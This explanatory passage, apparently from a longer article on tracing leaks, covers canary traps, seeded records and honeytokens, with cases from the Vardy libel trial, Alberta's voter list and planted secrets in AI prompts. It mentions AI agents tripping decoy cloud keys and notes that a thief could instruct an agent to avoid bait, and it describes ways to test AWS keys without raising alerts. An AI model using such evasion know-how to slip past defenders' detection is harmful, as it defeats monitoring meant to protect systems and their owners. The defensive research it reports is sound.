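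Nothing appeared in the paper, and two days later Rooney made her stories visible to everyone again. The Sun published the tale in mid-August, four months after the post, so it would have been a mistake to clear Vardy after three months without a story. On the day of the post, Vardy had messaged her agent, Caroline Watt, wondering whether Rooney was trying "to see if anyone gives it to the media", and she raised the possibility with Watt again six days later. Steyn thought this suspicion might have made the two women wait.

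Rooney resumed the test on 15 August and hid her stories from almost everyone else for nearly eight weeks. She posted more than fifty, mixing everyday scenes with inventions such as a new events company. Vardy and Watt guessed within a day that she was testing somebody. The Sun published the content of only one of them, her false 2 October post that the basement of her new house had flooded. The article appeared six days later and quoted "a source close to the couple" saying how upsetting the flood had been. The judge could not tell whether the women had supplied the quotation or the journalists had made it up.

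Rooney had to pay constant attention to keep the stories exclusive. At the end of August, she learned that two of her other followers were going to a barbecue at Vardy's house. If Vardy mentioned a story there, they would realise that they had not seen it, and Vardy might become suspicious, so Rooney let them see her stories that day. She told nobody about the plan, not even her publicist, Rachel Monk. When The Sun asked about gender selection, Monk told its reporter off the record that there was no chance the story was true, and the paper replied that it had a screenshot.

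Rooney also counted one match that was a coincidence. On 25 September she posted a hint that she might join *I'm a Celebrity*, a reality programme filmed in Australia. Three days later The Sun reported that she planned to revive her television career, without mentioning the programme. The journalist later gave unchallenged evidence that Vardy was not his source, and Rooney accepted this. A television comeback is too easy to guess to make a good test. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a newspaper would print such a story anyway, its appearance raises the probability that the suspect described earlier is the leaker from 20 per cent to less than 60 per cent. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability rises to about 99 per cent.

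An ordinary remark could have misled Rooney in the same way. In February, she had told Vardy privately that she might move back to Britain at Easter. Vardy and Watt thought this was a test and agreed to keep quiet. Four days later an article claimed that Rooney had threatened to come home, and Watt assured Vardy that she had told no one. If Rooney had meant the remark as a barium meal, the article would have seemed to point to the wrong source.

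### The findings about Vardy and her agent

On 9 October 2019 Rooney described the test on social media, listed the stories about Mexico, television and the basement, and said the leaks had come from "Rebekah Vardy's account". Vardy sued for libel. A judge ruled that readers would take "account" to mean Vardy herself, so Rooney had to prove that Vardy had regularly given private information to The Sun, not just that somebody had used her login.

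Watt also had access to the account. Vardy accepted that Watt might have passed on some of the posts, but denied knowing about or approving it. Computer experts could not establish who was responsible. The false stories had narrowed the suspects to two people, and the court had to rely on other evidence to decide what each had done.

Much of that evidence came from messages between Vardy and Watt. In January 2019, after The Sun ran a story about damage to Rooney's car, Rooney complained publicly that a follower she had accepted was betraying her. Watt wrote to Vardy that "it wasn't someone she trusted. It was me". Vardy had given Watt the details of Rooney's post and helped answer the newspaper's questions about the damage.

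Steyn found it likely that Watt had passed the information to the journalists, and that Vardy had known of this, condoned it and taken an active part. Vardy had sent Watt screenshots and pointed out posts that might interest the press. Steyn held the two women responsible for leaking eight posts. Only two of these, the gender-selection and basement stories, came from the test. Steyn left out Rooney's posts from a weekend away because too many other people had seen them.

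Some evidence was missing, including the original messages between the two women and every image they had exchanged. The judge concluded that the loss was deliberate and that the missing data would have supported Rooney's case, according to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022).

The judge dismissed Vardy's libel claim in July 2022 because Rooney's accusation was substantially true. Rooney had also argued that she reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. That defence failed, mainly because she had named Vardy to millions of people without first asking her for an explanation.

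## Invented entries in lists and databases

A false entry is easy to hide in a long list because hardly anyone reads the whole list. Publishers have long planted invented entries to prove that a rival had copied their work, which is a simpler aim than tracing a leak.

Mapmakers sometimes draw a street that does not exist, known as a trap street. In the 1930s an American firm, General Drafting, put an invented hamlet called Agloe at a crossroads in New York State. Agloe later appeared on a map by its competitor Rand McNally. In the usual telling, Rand McNally replied that the place was real because somebody had opened a shop at the crossroads and called it the Agloe General Store, taking the name from General Drafting's map.

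Dictionary publishers also use invented entries to detect copying. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* of 2001 defined "esquivalience" as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities. One of its editors had invented the word, which later appeared on Dictionary.com.

The best-known court case is *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a small telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its directory listings to Feist, which was compiling a directory for a much larger region. Feist used them anyway and hired people to check the 4,935 listings it wanted, but 1,309 entries in its 1983 directory were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious listings Rural had inserted to detect copying.

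Rural proved that Feist had copied listings from its directory, including four fake subscribers, but still lost the case. The court ruled that names and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody can own, and that putting them in alphabetical order is not original enough for copyright. The fake subscribers could not have identified a leaker, because every copy of Rural's directory contained the same ones. Rural didn't need to identify one, since Feist had published the copied listings under its own name.

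### A different false entry for each recipient

To trace a leak, the owner gives each recipient different invented entries and notes in the register who received which. Shehroze Farooqi and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *CanaryTrap* (2020), a study of apps that connect to Facebook. Despite the name, the method uses seeded records, not a canary trap.

People who install a Facebook app often share the e-mail address on their account with it. In one study, researchers installed 1,024 apps using addresses that had no other purpose, then watched for messages from strangers. They also checked a Facebook tool that shows users which advertisers have uploaded their contact details. Strangers wrote to addresses the researchers had given to sixteen of the apps. The misuse the study found included spam, ransomware and targeted advertising. Nine of the sixteen apps had disclosed a relationship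 with the sender. For the other seven, the researchers could not tell whether the developer had passed the address on or somebody had stolen it.

Sixteen out of 1,024 is under 2 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because an app could have sold an address to somebody who never used it. It may also be lower, because spammers guess addresses and a short one may attract junk without any leak. If each address had a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving such a message during the study, 1,024 addresses would produce about one false alarm. Spammers are much less likely to guess a long random address.

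An owner who cannot create so many addresses can arrange the apps in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, with one address for each row and one for each column. Each app receives the addresses for its row and its column, so the owner needs only 64. If a stranger writes to the addresses for row 5 and column 20, the likely source is the app where they cross. If two apps in different rows and columns leak, their addresses cross at four apps, two of which did not leak, so the owner has to check which row and column addresses received mail from the same sender.

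### Making an invented person believable

A fake voter needs a name that suits the district, a plausible address and a matching postal code. The details also have to stay believable over time, because real people move, marry and die. A fake voter still listed at the same flat after a century will stand out.

HoneyGen, a system that Maya Bercovitch and colleagues described in 2011, extracts rules from a real database and generates artificial records that obey them. It then scores each artificial record by its similarity to the real ones, so the owner can plant only those with the highest scores.

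Asaf Shabtai, Bercovitch and others ran two experiments for *Behavioral Study of Users When Interacting with Active Honeytokens* (2016). In the first, participants struggled to tell generated records from genuine ones. The second gave participants opportunities to misuse data in a simulated bank database, where some of the loan requests were fake. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the database contained fakes and that their use of it would be monitored. To the researchers' surprise, those participants behaved no differently from the rest.

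This result is encouraging for someone tracing a leak, because it suggests that people can know about seeding and still be unable to avoid it. It is less encouraging for an owner who hopes that a warning will deter misuse, though real employees may take a warning more seriously than participants in an experiment, who don't risk losing their jobs. The first experiment also tested only whether people could recognise a fake by looking at it. A thief who checks the records against another database, as Feist's staff checked Rural's listings, has a better chance of removing the fakes.

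Seeded records can waste honest people's time, as when a party canvasser asks at a door for somebody who has never lived there. A fake patient could also distort a medical study. The owner can limit the harm by planting few records, keeping them out of the master copy, and avoiding the names and telephone numbers of real people. In a mailing list, the owner can give the fake customer a staff member's address, so that any unauthorised mail to that customer reaches someone who is expecting it.

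### How many seeds a list needs

A leaker may release only part of a list, and that part may contain no seeds. Suppose a random fraction *f* of the list leaks. Each seed has a probability of 1 − *f* of being left out. If the list holds *s* seeds, the probability that all of them are left out is (1 − *f*)<sup>*s*</sup>, so the probability that at least one appears is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*s*</sup>.

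If a list contains 87 invented entries and someone copies a random 5 per cent of it, the chance that the copy includes at least one invented entry is 1 − 0.95<sup>87</sup>, or about 99 per cent. The formula assumes that each invented entry is copied or missed independently of the others, which is very nearly true for a long list.

| Seeds in the list | 0.1% leaks | 1% leaks | 5% leaks | 20% leaks |
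|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 87 | 8% | 58% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The formula does not include the size of the list, so 87 seeds work as well in a list of three million as in one of thirty thousand, provided the same fraction leaks. But the same fraction of the longer list is far more people. A leaker who publishes 3,000 names out of three million has released 0.1 per cent of the list, and those names will probably include none of the 87 seeds.

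If the leaker tries to clean the list, the owner has to multiply *f* by the proportion of seeds that survive. When a fifth survive, a 5 per cent sample is as likely to reveal a seed as a 1 per cent sample of an uncleaned list, so 87 seeds give a 58 per cent chance of revealing at least one, instead of 99 per cent.

Leaks are often not random samples. Somebody might publish only the voters in a single district, for example. If a province has 87 districts of equal size and the owner scatters 87 seeds at random, a given district has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Putting one seed in each district removes that risk, but a leaker who finds one then knows that the district probably contains no others.

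### Alberta's fake voters

The leak of Alberta's voter list in 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of tracing by seeded records. Elections Alberta's *Alleged Inappropriate Distribution of List of Electors* (2026) explains that sections 18 to 20 of the province's Election Act govern who may receive the list and how they may use it. A registered party may use it to communicate with voters, raise money and recruit members. Third parties may not receive it. The Centurion Project, the separatist group that put the data online, was a third-party advertiser, so it had no right to the list regardless of who supplied it.

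The legal basis for the fake names is less clear from the public record. In *It Seems That Trump Linked MAGA Operatives LEAKED Private Voter Database*, Blundell attributes the practice to section 18(7) of the Act and writes that investigators found one fake voter per riding, or electoral district, which would make 87 province-wide. His newsletter is fiercely partisan, and Elections Alberta's statements on the breach confirm neither the section nor the number. According to a CBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*, the court heard only that each list has "a certain number" of fictitious names. The agency has a good reason to be vague, since knowing the number would help a thief tell whether they had found all the fake names.

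### The warning in March and the tip in April

Elections Alberta might have identified the copy four weeks earlier than it did. In *Elections Alberta's massive failure could have put people in danger*, the journalist Jen Gerson writes that an anonymous source joined the Centurion Project with a throwaway e-mail account and could immediately access what appeared to be millions of voters' details. The data included polling and electoral districts, which suggested an official list. Gerson reported this to the agency on 31 March.

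On 10 April the province's election commissioner, Paula Hale, replied that the evidence was "compelling" but that she could not investigate further, because nothing proved the group had obtained the data illegally. Gerson objects that an investigator could easily have settled this by signing up and searching for a few of the fake names.

In its message of 1 May, Elections Alberta blamed a change in the law, which since 2025 has required it to have "reasonable grounds to believe an offence has occurred" before it can start an investigation. It had warned legislators that the new rule would stop it from questioning anyone or reviewing records until it was satisfied that somebody had broken the law. The office of Mickey Amery, the justice minister who introduced the rule, called it "completely inaccurate" to blame his legislation for the delay, according to *Alberta’s elections agency calls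 for stricter voter list changes, more authority* (Farrell, 2026). Gerson has a strong point, because a name search takes minutes and could have supplied the proof that Hale lacked. But if the agency read the law correctly, it could not search for that proof until it already had much of it.

The agency received what it called credible information on 27 April and began its inquiries at once. The next day the chief electoral officer, Gordon McClure, wrote to people associated with the Centurion Project, telling them to stop using the list. The database stayed online, and on 29 April agency representatives, supported by police officers, delivered the letter by hand at a Centurion meeting in Edmonton.

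On the morning of 30 April, the agency applied for an emergency injunction without the other side present. Justice John Little barred the Centurion Project from using the list and gave the project and the Republican Party of Alberta four days to name everyone with access. The database was offline by late morning.

The agency's lawyer, Joey Redman, told the judge, "I can say for certainty what list it was," according to CityNews' *Injunction granted to shutter database of Alberta voter info published by separatists* (2026). He could not yet say how it had changed hands. Some later reports were less careful. Global News, for example, reported the agency as saying that the party's copy "was given to" the Centurion Project, which suggests a deliberate transfer that the fake names cannot establish.

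### How the party and the separatists responded

Cameron Davies, the leader of the Republican Party, said on the day of the injunction that the agency had not officially contacted his party. He said the party had already told the Centurion Project not to use any information that might have come from it, and he promised to co-operate fully.

David Parker, who led the Centurion Project, posted a photograph of a telephone directory and joked that somebody should call the police. He told Global News that the database contained public information and that his group had "legally rented it". The next day the group announced that it had shut down its app until it could ensure the data complied with privacy law.

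The fake names are strong evidence against the claim that the data came from public sources, because they existed only in the party's copy of the list. The group could still have rented the data, however. Its unnamed supplier could have obtained the party's copy, lawfully or not, and passed it on without saying where it came from.

Once the register had pointed to the party, Alberta's privacy law hampered one of the inquiries. Diane McLeod, the province's privacy commissioner, told Global News that the Personal Information Protection Act does not apply to political parties. Her inquiry, announced in *Office of the Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner issues notice of investigation* (2026), therefore concerns the Centurion Project, where the list surfaced, and not the party that had held it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and Elections Alberta are conducting their own investigations.

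### Tracing the people who saw the list

The fake names could not show who had looked at the database, so the agency relied on the Centurion Project's own account. The agency sent cease-and-desist letters to 566 people the group had identified, including the 21 with full copies. But two reporters from The Canadian Press had also opened the database, and one never received a letter. After that reporter pointed this out, the agency said it had information suggesting that the group's list was incomplete, Global News reported.

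The real number of viewers may be in the thousands, according to an agency estimate in Narcity's *Alberta government argues voter list changes won't affect upcoming referendum*. Many may be impossible to identify. Gerson's source gave no name or other traceable details when signing up, and The Canadian Press found that anyone with the link could search the site without proving their identity.

The agency also asked Parker to swear that he would stop using the list. He refused, and his lawyer, Chad Williamson, called the demand an "unconstitutional trap" because it would force Parker to give sworn evidence during an investigation that could lead to charges.

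### Fake names as a check on petitions

The leak also created a risk that somebody would copy names from the list onto a petition. The Western Standard, an Alberta news site, reported that Naheed Nenshi, the leader of the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP), had raised this concern about the petition for a referendum on independence. On 1 May, Elections Alberta began searching all incoming petitions for the Republican Party's fake voters. These included a petition against coal mining and two to recall members of the legislature. Its staff also continued to contact a random sample of signatories.

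By the sampling formula, if the party's copy contained 87 invented names among 2.96 million, a forger who copied 10,000 names at random would have a 26 per cent chance of including at least one invented name. The chance would rise to 77 per cent at 50,000 names and 99 per cent at about 150,000. A forger who chose only people they knew to be real would include none. A petition without invented names could therefore still contain thousands of forged signatures, which is a good reason to keep contacting signatories.

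### What parties may receive now

On 17 September the Alberta government changed its voter list rules until the end of 2026. CP24's *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach* (2026) reported that parties would receive only the number of voters in each municipality and voting area, without names, addresses or telephone numbers. A list of totals contains little worth stealing. The agency also could not add an invented person to it, and could mark it only by falsifying some of the totals.

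The NDP challenged the change in court before the referendum on 19 October. It argued that the new list prevented parties from contacting voters and made it harder for their observers to check the vote. Its lawyer, Sandeep Dhir, said the document "may as well be called the list of bananas". Justice John Gill dismissed the challenge on 8 October. He found that the government had the power to make the change and that observers did not need voters' details, according to Western Standard's *Court denies Alberta NDP injunction request to stop order temporarily restricting access*.

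The government introduced a permanent replacement, Bill 44, on 23 November. It would give the full provincial list only to parties that have won a seat or run candidates in at least half of the ridings. Smaller parties would receive the names only for the ridings they contest. Western Standard's *UCP proposes crackdown on access to voters list, million-dollar penalties for misuse* adds that each party would pay a refundable deposit of $100,000. The maximum fine for misuse would rise from $100,000 to $1 million, and recipients would be liable if their copy leaked. The fake names would become more important under the bill, because this liability is hard to enforce unless the agency can show whose copy leaked.

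In its annual report of 1 December, Elections Alberta asked the government to go further by letting it withhold the list when it believes the public interest is at stake, and by lowering the threshold for starting investigations. It argued that higher penalties would not deter anyone if it could not investigate. Farrell reported that day that the RCMP's inquiry and others were still under way. Seven months after the injunction, none of the investigators had publicly explained how the list had changed hands.

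## Honeytokens that send an alert when used

Investigators could use Alberta's fake voters to identify the leaked list only after an informant had told them where it was. A canary token needs no informant, because it alerts its owner when someone opens, fetches or tries it. But a careful thief may do none of these.

### The hospital record of John F. Kennedy

Augusto Paes de Barros, a Brazilian security specialist, suggested the word "honeytoken" on a mailing list in February 2003. He adapted it from "honeypot", a decoy computer whose owner watches to see who breaks in. Lance Spitzner, who had founded a research group that used honeypots to study attackers, popularized the word that July in his article *Honeytokens: The Other Honeypot*. He defined a honeytoken as a honeypot that is not a computer.

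One of Spitzner's examples was a fake hospital record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. No doctor would need to open it, so anyone who did was probably snooping. He also suggested planting an e-mail containing login details for a decoy system in an executive's mailbox. Anyone who tried those details must have read the executive's mail.

The practice is older than the term "honeytoken". In 1987 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, wanted to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace his telephone line. Stoll wrote dull, official-looking documents about an invented missile-defence network, including an offer to mail further papers to anyone who asked. About three months later, a man in Pittsburgh wrote to ask for them. The intruder was in Hanover, West Germany, and Stoll had set the files so that ordinary users could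 not read them. The letter was therefore strong evidence that the intruder had passed on what he found.

### A web address or a hostname

The simplest canary token is a web address that appears in only one place. The owner ends it with a long string of random characters so that nobody will type it by chance. The owner then leaves it somewhere tempting, such as in a file called "passwords". When somebody follows the link, the web server looks up the random characters in the register and e-mails the owner. Canarytokens, a free tool from the security company Thinkst, creates such addresses and sends the alerts.

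The alert contains the time, the IP address the request came from, and the browser's description of itself. The IP address usually identifies an internet provider and a rough location. If the thief uses a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another computer, the owner sees only the relay's address.

A token can also be a hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a computer. Before connecting to a hostname, a computer looks up the matching IP address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup reaches a DNS server that the owner controls, which sends the alert. A hostname can therefore trigger an alert even if a firewall blocks the connection. But the alert contains less information, because the lookup normally passes through a relay run by an internet provider or a company such as Google, so the owner sees the relay's address instead of the thief's.

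Neither token sends an alert if the thief reads the address without opening it. A thief who notices that the address looks odd can also open it from a café to make the visit harder to trace.

### A document that fetches an image

A Word file can contain an instruction to load an image from the web. The owner can make this image a single transparent pixel with a unique address. When somebody opens the file, Word requests the image even if they don't click on anything, and the owner receives the same details as for a web link.

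Many things can stop the request. Word opens files from the internet in Protected View, which does not load remote images until the reader chooses to edit the file. Most PDF readers ask before they connect to a website. A thief can also read the file offline or open it in a program that ignores the instruction. Text copied into a new file does not contain the instruction, and neither does a photograph of the page.

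This kind of token also differs from a planted password when used to trace leaks, because honest recipients set off the alert too when they open the document. The owner has to look for signs that the document was opened again from an unexpected place, which may only mean that the recipient is working from a hotel.

US Navy prosecutors tried something similar in 2019, during the court martial of Edward Gallagher, a Navy SEAL accused of murder. They wanted to know who was leaking court documents, so they sent the defence lawyers and a journalist at *Navy Times* e-mails with a tracker hidden in an image. The image was an unfamiliar logo of an eagle on the scales of justice, which made the lawyers suspicious. The judge removed the lead prosecutor from the case.

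### A cloud key that works but has no power

Thieves who break into company computers often look for access keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A key consists of an identifier, which is not secret, and a 40-character secret that a program uses to sign each request. AWS checks the signature first, then whether the user the key belongs to has permission for the requested action.

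To make a token, the owner creates a user with no permissions in an empty AWS account and plants that user's key in, say, a configuration file. When someone uses the key, AWS accepts the request's signature because the key is genuine, but it refuses all but a few harmless requests, such as looking up which user the key belongs to. AWS records the attempt in the account's log, and a program that monitors the log alerts the owner, usually within minutes.

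The alert contains the key's identifier, the time, the IP address, a description of the software used and the action the thief attempted. The action is especially useful because it can show the thief's motive. A thief who tries to list stored files wants data, while one who tries to start fifty powerful computers probably wants free computing.

A thief who never tries the key sets off no alert. Some thieves have also been able to check a key without triggering one. In 2018 Rhino Security Labs, an American security firm, found that certain AWS services did not log requests but revealed the user's name in their error messages, so a thief could send one of them a request and recognise the naming style of a popular token service. In 2023 the researcher Tal Be'ery showed how to calculate the account number from the key's identifier without contacting AWS. If the number belongs to a known maker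 of tokens, the thief can avoid using the key. An owner can defeat both checks by creating keys in an account whose number and user names mean nothing to outsiders.

### The odds that a thief touches a token

Suppose a thief finds *m* real credentials and *k* tokens, cannot tell them apart, and tries one at random. The probability of touching a token is

*k*/(*m* + *k*).

If an intruder tries one key at random, three tokens mixed with seven real keys give a 30 per cent chance of an alarm. To reach 50 per cent, the owner needs as many tokens as real keys.

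Thieves seldom try only one credential. If a thief tries *r* different credentials, the chance of missing every token is the number of ways to choose *r* real keys divided by the number of ways to choose *r* credentials from the real keys and tokens combined. With seven real keys, three tokens and three tries, that is 35/120, or 29 per cent, so the chance of an alert is 71 per cent.

| Tokens among 7 real keys | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 5 tries |
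|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| 7 | 50% | 77% | 90% | 99% |

An alarm may still come too late. A thief who tries a real key first can do damage before reaching a token.

Automated attackers tend to try everything. Tracebit, which sells decoy credentials, had AI agents built on five leading models explore an imitation of a company's AWS account. The decoys raised an alert in every case, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). However, the agents were told to explore, and Tracebit has a commercial interest in the result. A thief who expects honeytokens could also tell an agent to avoid tempting keys.

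### Decoys that look wrong

The formula assumes that the thief chooses at random. If the thief is only a quarter as likely to choose a given token as a given real key, three tokens count as three-quarters of a key, and the chance of an alarm on the first try falls from 30 per cent to 0.75/7.75, or about 10 per cent. If each token is three times as likely to be chosen as a real key, perhaps because its file name promises access to the payroll, the chance rises to 9/16, or 56 per cent.

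Researchers have measured this effect for honeywords, which Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed in 2013 as a way to detect stolen password files. A website stores each user's real password, in scrambled form, among 19 false ones. A separate computer records which one is real. If a thief steals the file, unscrambles the passwords and logs in with a false one, that computer raises an alarm. A thief who guesses blindly has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real password, so 95 per cent of first attempts should raise the alarm.

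In 2018 Ding Wang and colleagues tested the methods that Juels and Rivest had suggested for generating the false passwords. A simulated thief who tried the most commonly used password first picked the real one about 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, so the alarm went off about 70 per cent of the time. The real passwords stood out because people choose things like a pet's name and a birth year, and a program that swaps a few characters at random produces decoys that nobody would choose.

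An AWS secret is easier to imitate, because Amazon generates secrets at random and a working honeytoken is a real one. An attacker is more likely to recognize the honeytoken from its surroundings. A key may look like bait if it is in a file that nobody has edited for three years, or if it appears in no program.

### From an alarm to a recipient

As with other markers, the owner has to put a different key in each copy to learn which one leaked. Nobody could realistically set off a token by chance, because a 40-character AWS secret has about 2<sup>240</sup> possible values. But the owner needs to rule out theft of the register, since anyone who has it could set off any recipient's token.

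False alarms are a much greater problem with links than with keys. Many companies' e-mail filters open every link in an incoming message to check for malware. Chat programs fetch a linked page to show a preview, and search engines fetch pages to index them. Some antivirus products send suspicious files to a laboratory, where software opens them.

Suppose an owner sends a personal link to each of 1,000 people and automatic scanners open 3 per cent of the links. The owner receives about 30 false alarms, so if one person leaks the document, only about one alert in 31 is real. The register correctly identifies whose link was opened in every case, but in about 30 of them the recipient's own security software opened it.

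The owner can send harmless links to the same recipients beforehand and note which ones scanners open. Putting a key on the linked page is a better precaution. A scanner will usually fetch the page and stop, whereas someone who tries the key has read the page and wanted access. A 2026 experiment on AI services used both links and keys, and the difference between them mattered to its results.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

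Many companies use AI models through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models under one account. The aggregator forwards each prompt to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own or rented computers. The provider may forward the prompt again, and every company that handles it can read the whole prompt and the answer. A customer can ask for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which means that nobody routinely stores the prompt or the answer after processing the request, but the customer has no easy way to check this.

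HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit and is chief research officer at the industrial-security company Dragos, used canary tokens to check for leaks from AI services. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used services. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that each prompt contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty AWS account. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, also lists passwords for remote servers and references to private code repositories. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so any later use would identify the route the prompt had taken.

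The team also had to work out those routes. When a request fails, a provider's error message sometimes contains another company's error message, which shows that the request was passed on. A request to look at an image can also show this, because the computer that fetches the image reveals its IP address. Under30CEO reported that the team mapped about 2,000 routes this way, and that hundreds of them included a system the team could not identify.

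Moore may have needed two million prompts because thefts can be brief. If Moore had divided the prompts evenly among 2,000 routes and about 140 days, each route would have received seven a day. A theft that lasted an hour on one route would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of picking up a token.

### Thefts at three hosts

On 19 November, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) announced that the prompts had revealed breaches at three providers, theft of prompts and ignored ZDR settings. Dragos did not name the providers, and none of them knew it had been breached until the researchers contacted it.

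In the worst case, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. With these requests, they looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models in Moore's account, and tried to add their own users so that they could return later, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which drew on an account in Ars Technica.

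The leak was more serious than the figure of about 200 keys out of two million prompts, or 0.01 per cent, might suggest. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an account by the community site anoni.net, explains that the thieves took every request the researchers sent to that provider during a few short periods. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems at the same times, so the thieves almost certainly copied those as well.

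The pattern also makes a leak from Dragos's own register unlikely. Anyone who stole the register would have had keys from every provider and every month, not just a complete set from one provider during a few short periods.

The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them, so Moore concluded that the thieves were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. This would also explain how ZDR requests can be stolen, since a promise not to store a prompt doesn't prevent a thief from copying it on arrival. At the other two breached providers, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR.

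The earliest breach began in mid-July, and people were still using the planted secrets in November, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

The second problem arose in some online marketplaces, where anyone with access to an AI model can resell that access and each request goes to the cheapest seller. Dragos found that sellers could read and keep customers' prompts without a break-in, by switching on ordinary logging.

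Moore traced this by sending the same request to the same model through different resellers, changing only the secrets in it. If somebody later tries only the login sent through reseller B, the reader was probably B or someone B shared the prompt with. If somebody tries the logins from every reseller, suspicion falls on something the routes share, such as the company that runs the model.

The people who tried these logins also behaved differently from the thieves at the breached hosts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reported that they appeared to be individuals on home internet connections who tried to log in to the test servers one attempt at a time. Dragos did not name the marketplace or indicate that it was connected to OpenRouter.

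### Links opened despite a privacy setting

The evidence for the third problem came mainly from links. From July to October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched the web addresses in more than half of the prompts that Moore's team sent to its models. For prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. Prompts sent to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same fetches, so customers who chose an American company could not assume that their prompts stayed with it.

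A fetched link shows that some system extracted the address from the prompt, but not that a person read the prompt or that anyone kept the rest of it. In an explanation published on 24 November, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax said it had since disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs. It also said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

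If that is right, many of the alerts resembled those an e-mail filter causes. But they were not false alarms in this experiment, because Moore was testing whether companies handled prompts as promised. Storing an address from a ZDR prompt in a log breaks that promise even if no person ever looks at it.

Automatic scanning explains some other alerts less well. Cybernews reported that one link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, on the site Techno-Science, describes a link that somebody opened from China 24 days after the team sent it, and that several devices opened afterwards. One fairly innocent possibility is that an engineer found an odd address in a security log and pasted it into a chat to ask about it. Even then, the address would have been kept for more than three weeks after the request.

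### Which providers OpenRouter removed

OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the access points through which providers offer particular models, in some cases as a precaution. It said the findings did not show any breach of its own systems.

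Reports disagree about which three providers OpenRouter removed. Enter.co, a Colombian technology site, lists Together AI, Phala and Novita, citing BleepingComputer and OpenRouter's statement. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, based on a post on X.

OpenRouter's statement supports neither list, because it does not name the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Under a separate heading, it lists Phala, Novita and Together as companies that had published security notices. OpenRouter added that not all affected providers had published one. Somebody probably produced the first list by mistaking the three companies with notices for the three removed providers. Miller's list also conflicts with Enter.co's report that Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily. OpenRouter still had not named the removed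 providers by 1 December, so their identities remain unconfirmed.

### What other companies confirmed

Dragos sells security products and benefits when customers worry about leaks, so the providers' own notices are valuable evidence. The providers had little reason to admit to problems that did not exist. Enter.co summarised three of the notices.

Together AI reported that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An outsider used the credential to download stored samples of prompts sent to three models in June and July. Phala reported that an attacker had broken into a server that handled requests from OpenRouter to a DeepSeek model. The break-in affected requests on 21 and 22 October and possibly until 8 November. Novita admitted that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

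These notices confirm that outsiders obtained prompts from two providers and that a third forwarded prompts to a company its customers may not have expected. Phala's dates fall within the period of the worst theft Dragos described, but neither company has publicly connected the two. Novita's error and MiniMax's scanning together show how a prompt sent to one company could cause another to open a link.

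The reseller finding has much less outside support. Dragos has not named the marketplace, and no reseller has admitted to reading prompts. The test logins are good evidence that somebody read them, but outsiders cannot judge how common the practice is. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment does not show that AI providers in general disclose their customers' prompts.

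OpenRouter is now adapting Moore's method to check its providers continuously, and requires proof that an endpoint is safe before restoring its ZDR status. The repeated tests may be less reliable because providers now know that some prompts contain tokens. A provider that wants to pass could stop opening links but keep storing the prompts, and a test that relies on links would miss this.

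## Marking codes that hold when recipients compare copies

A canary trap that works against a single leaker can accuse an innocent person if two recipients work together. In the four-paragraph document, the version number of the last paragraph is the sum of the first three version numbers, modulo 6. Suppose one recipient holds versions (1, 2, 3, 0) and another holds (4, 2, 5, 5). They publish only the first three paragraphs, taking the first paragraph from the first recipient's copy and the third from the second recipient's. The second paragraph is the same in both copies, so the leak contains versions (1, 2, 5).

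The owner applies the rule, finds that the missing paragraph should be version (1 + 2 + 5) mod 6 = 2, and looks up (1, 2, 5, 2) in the register. If the owner picked the 96 copies at random from the 216 that the rule allows, there is a 44 per cent chance that somebody holds that copy, and that person had nothing to do with the leak. Otherwise the register contains no match, and the owner at least learns that something is wrong.

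If the pair had published all four paragraphs, the check would have exposed the mixing, but not who did it.

### What colluders can change

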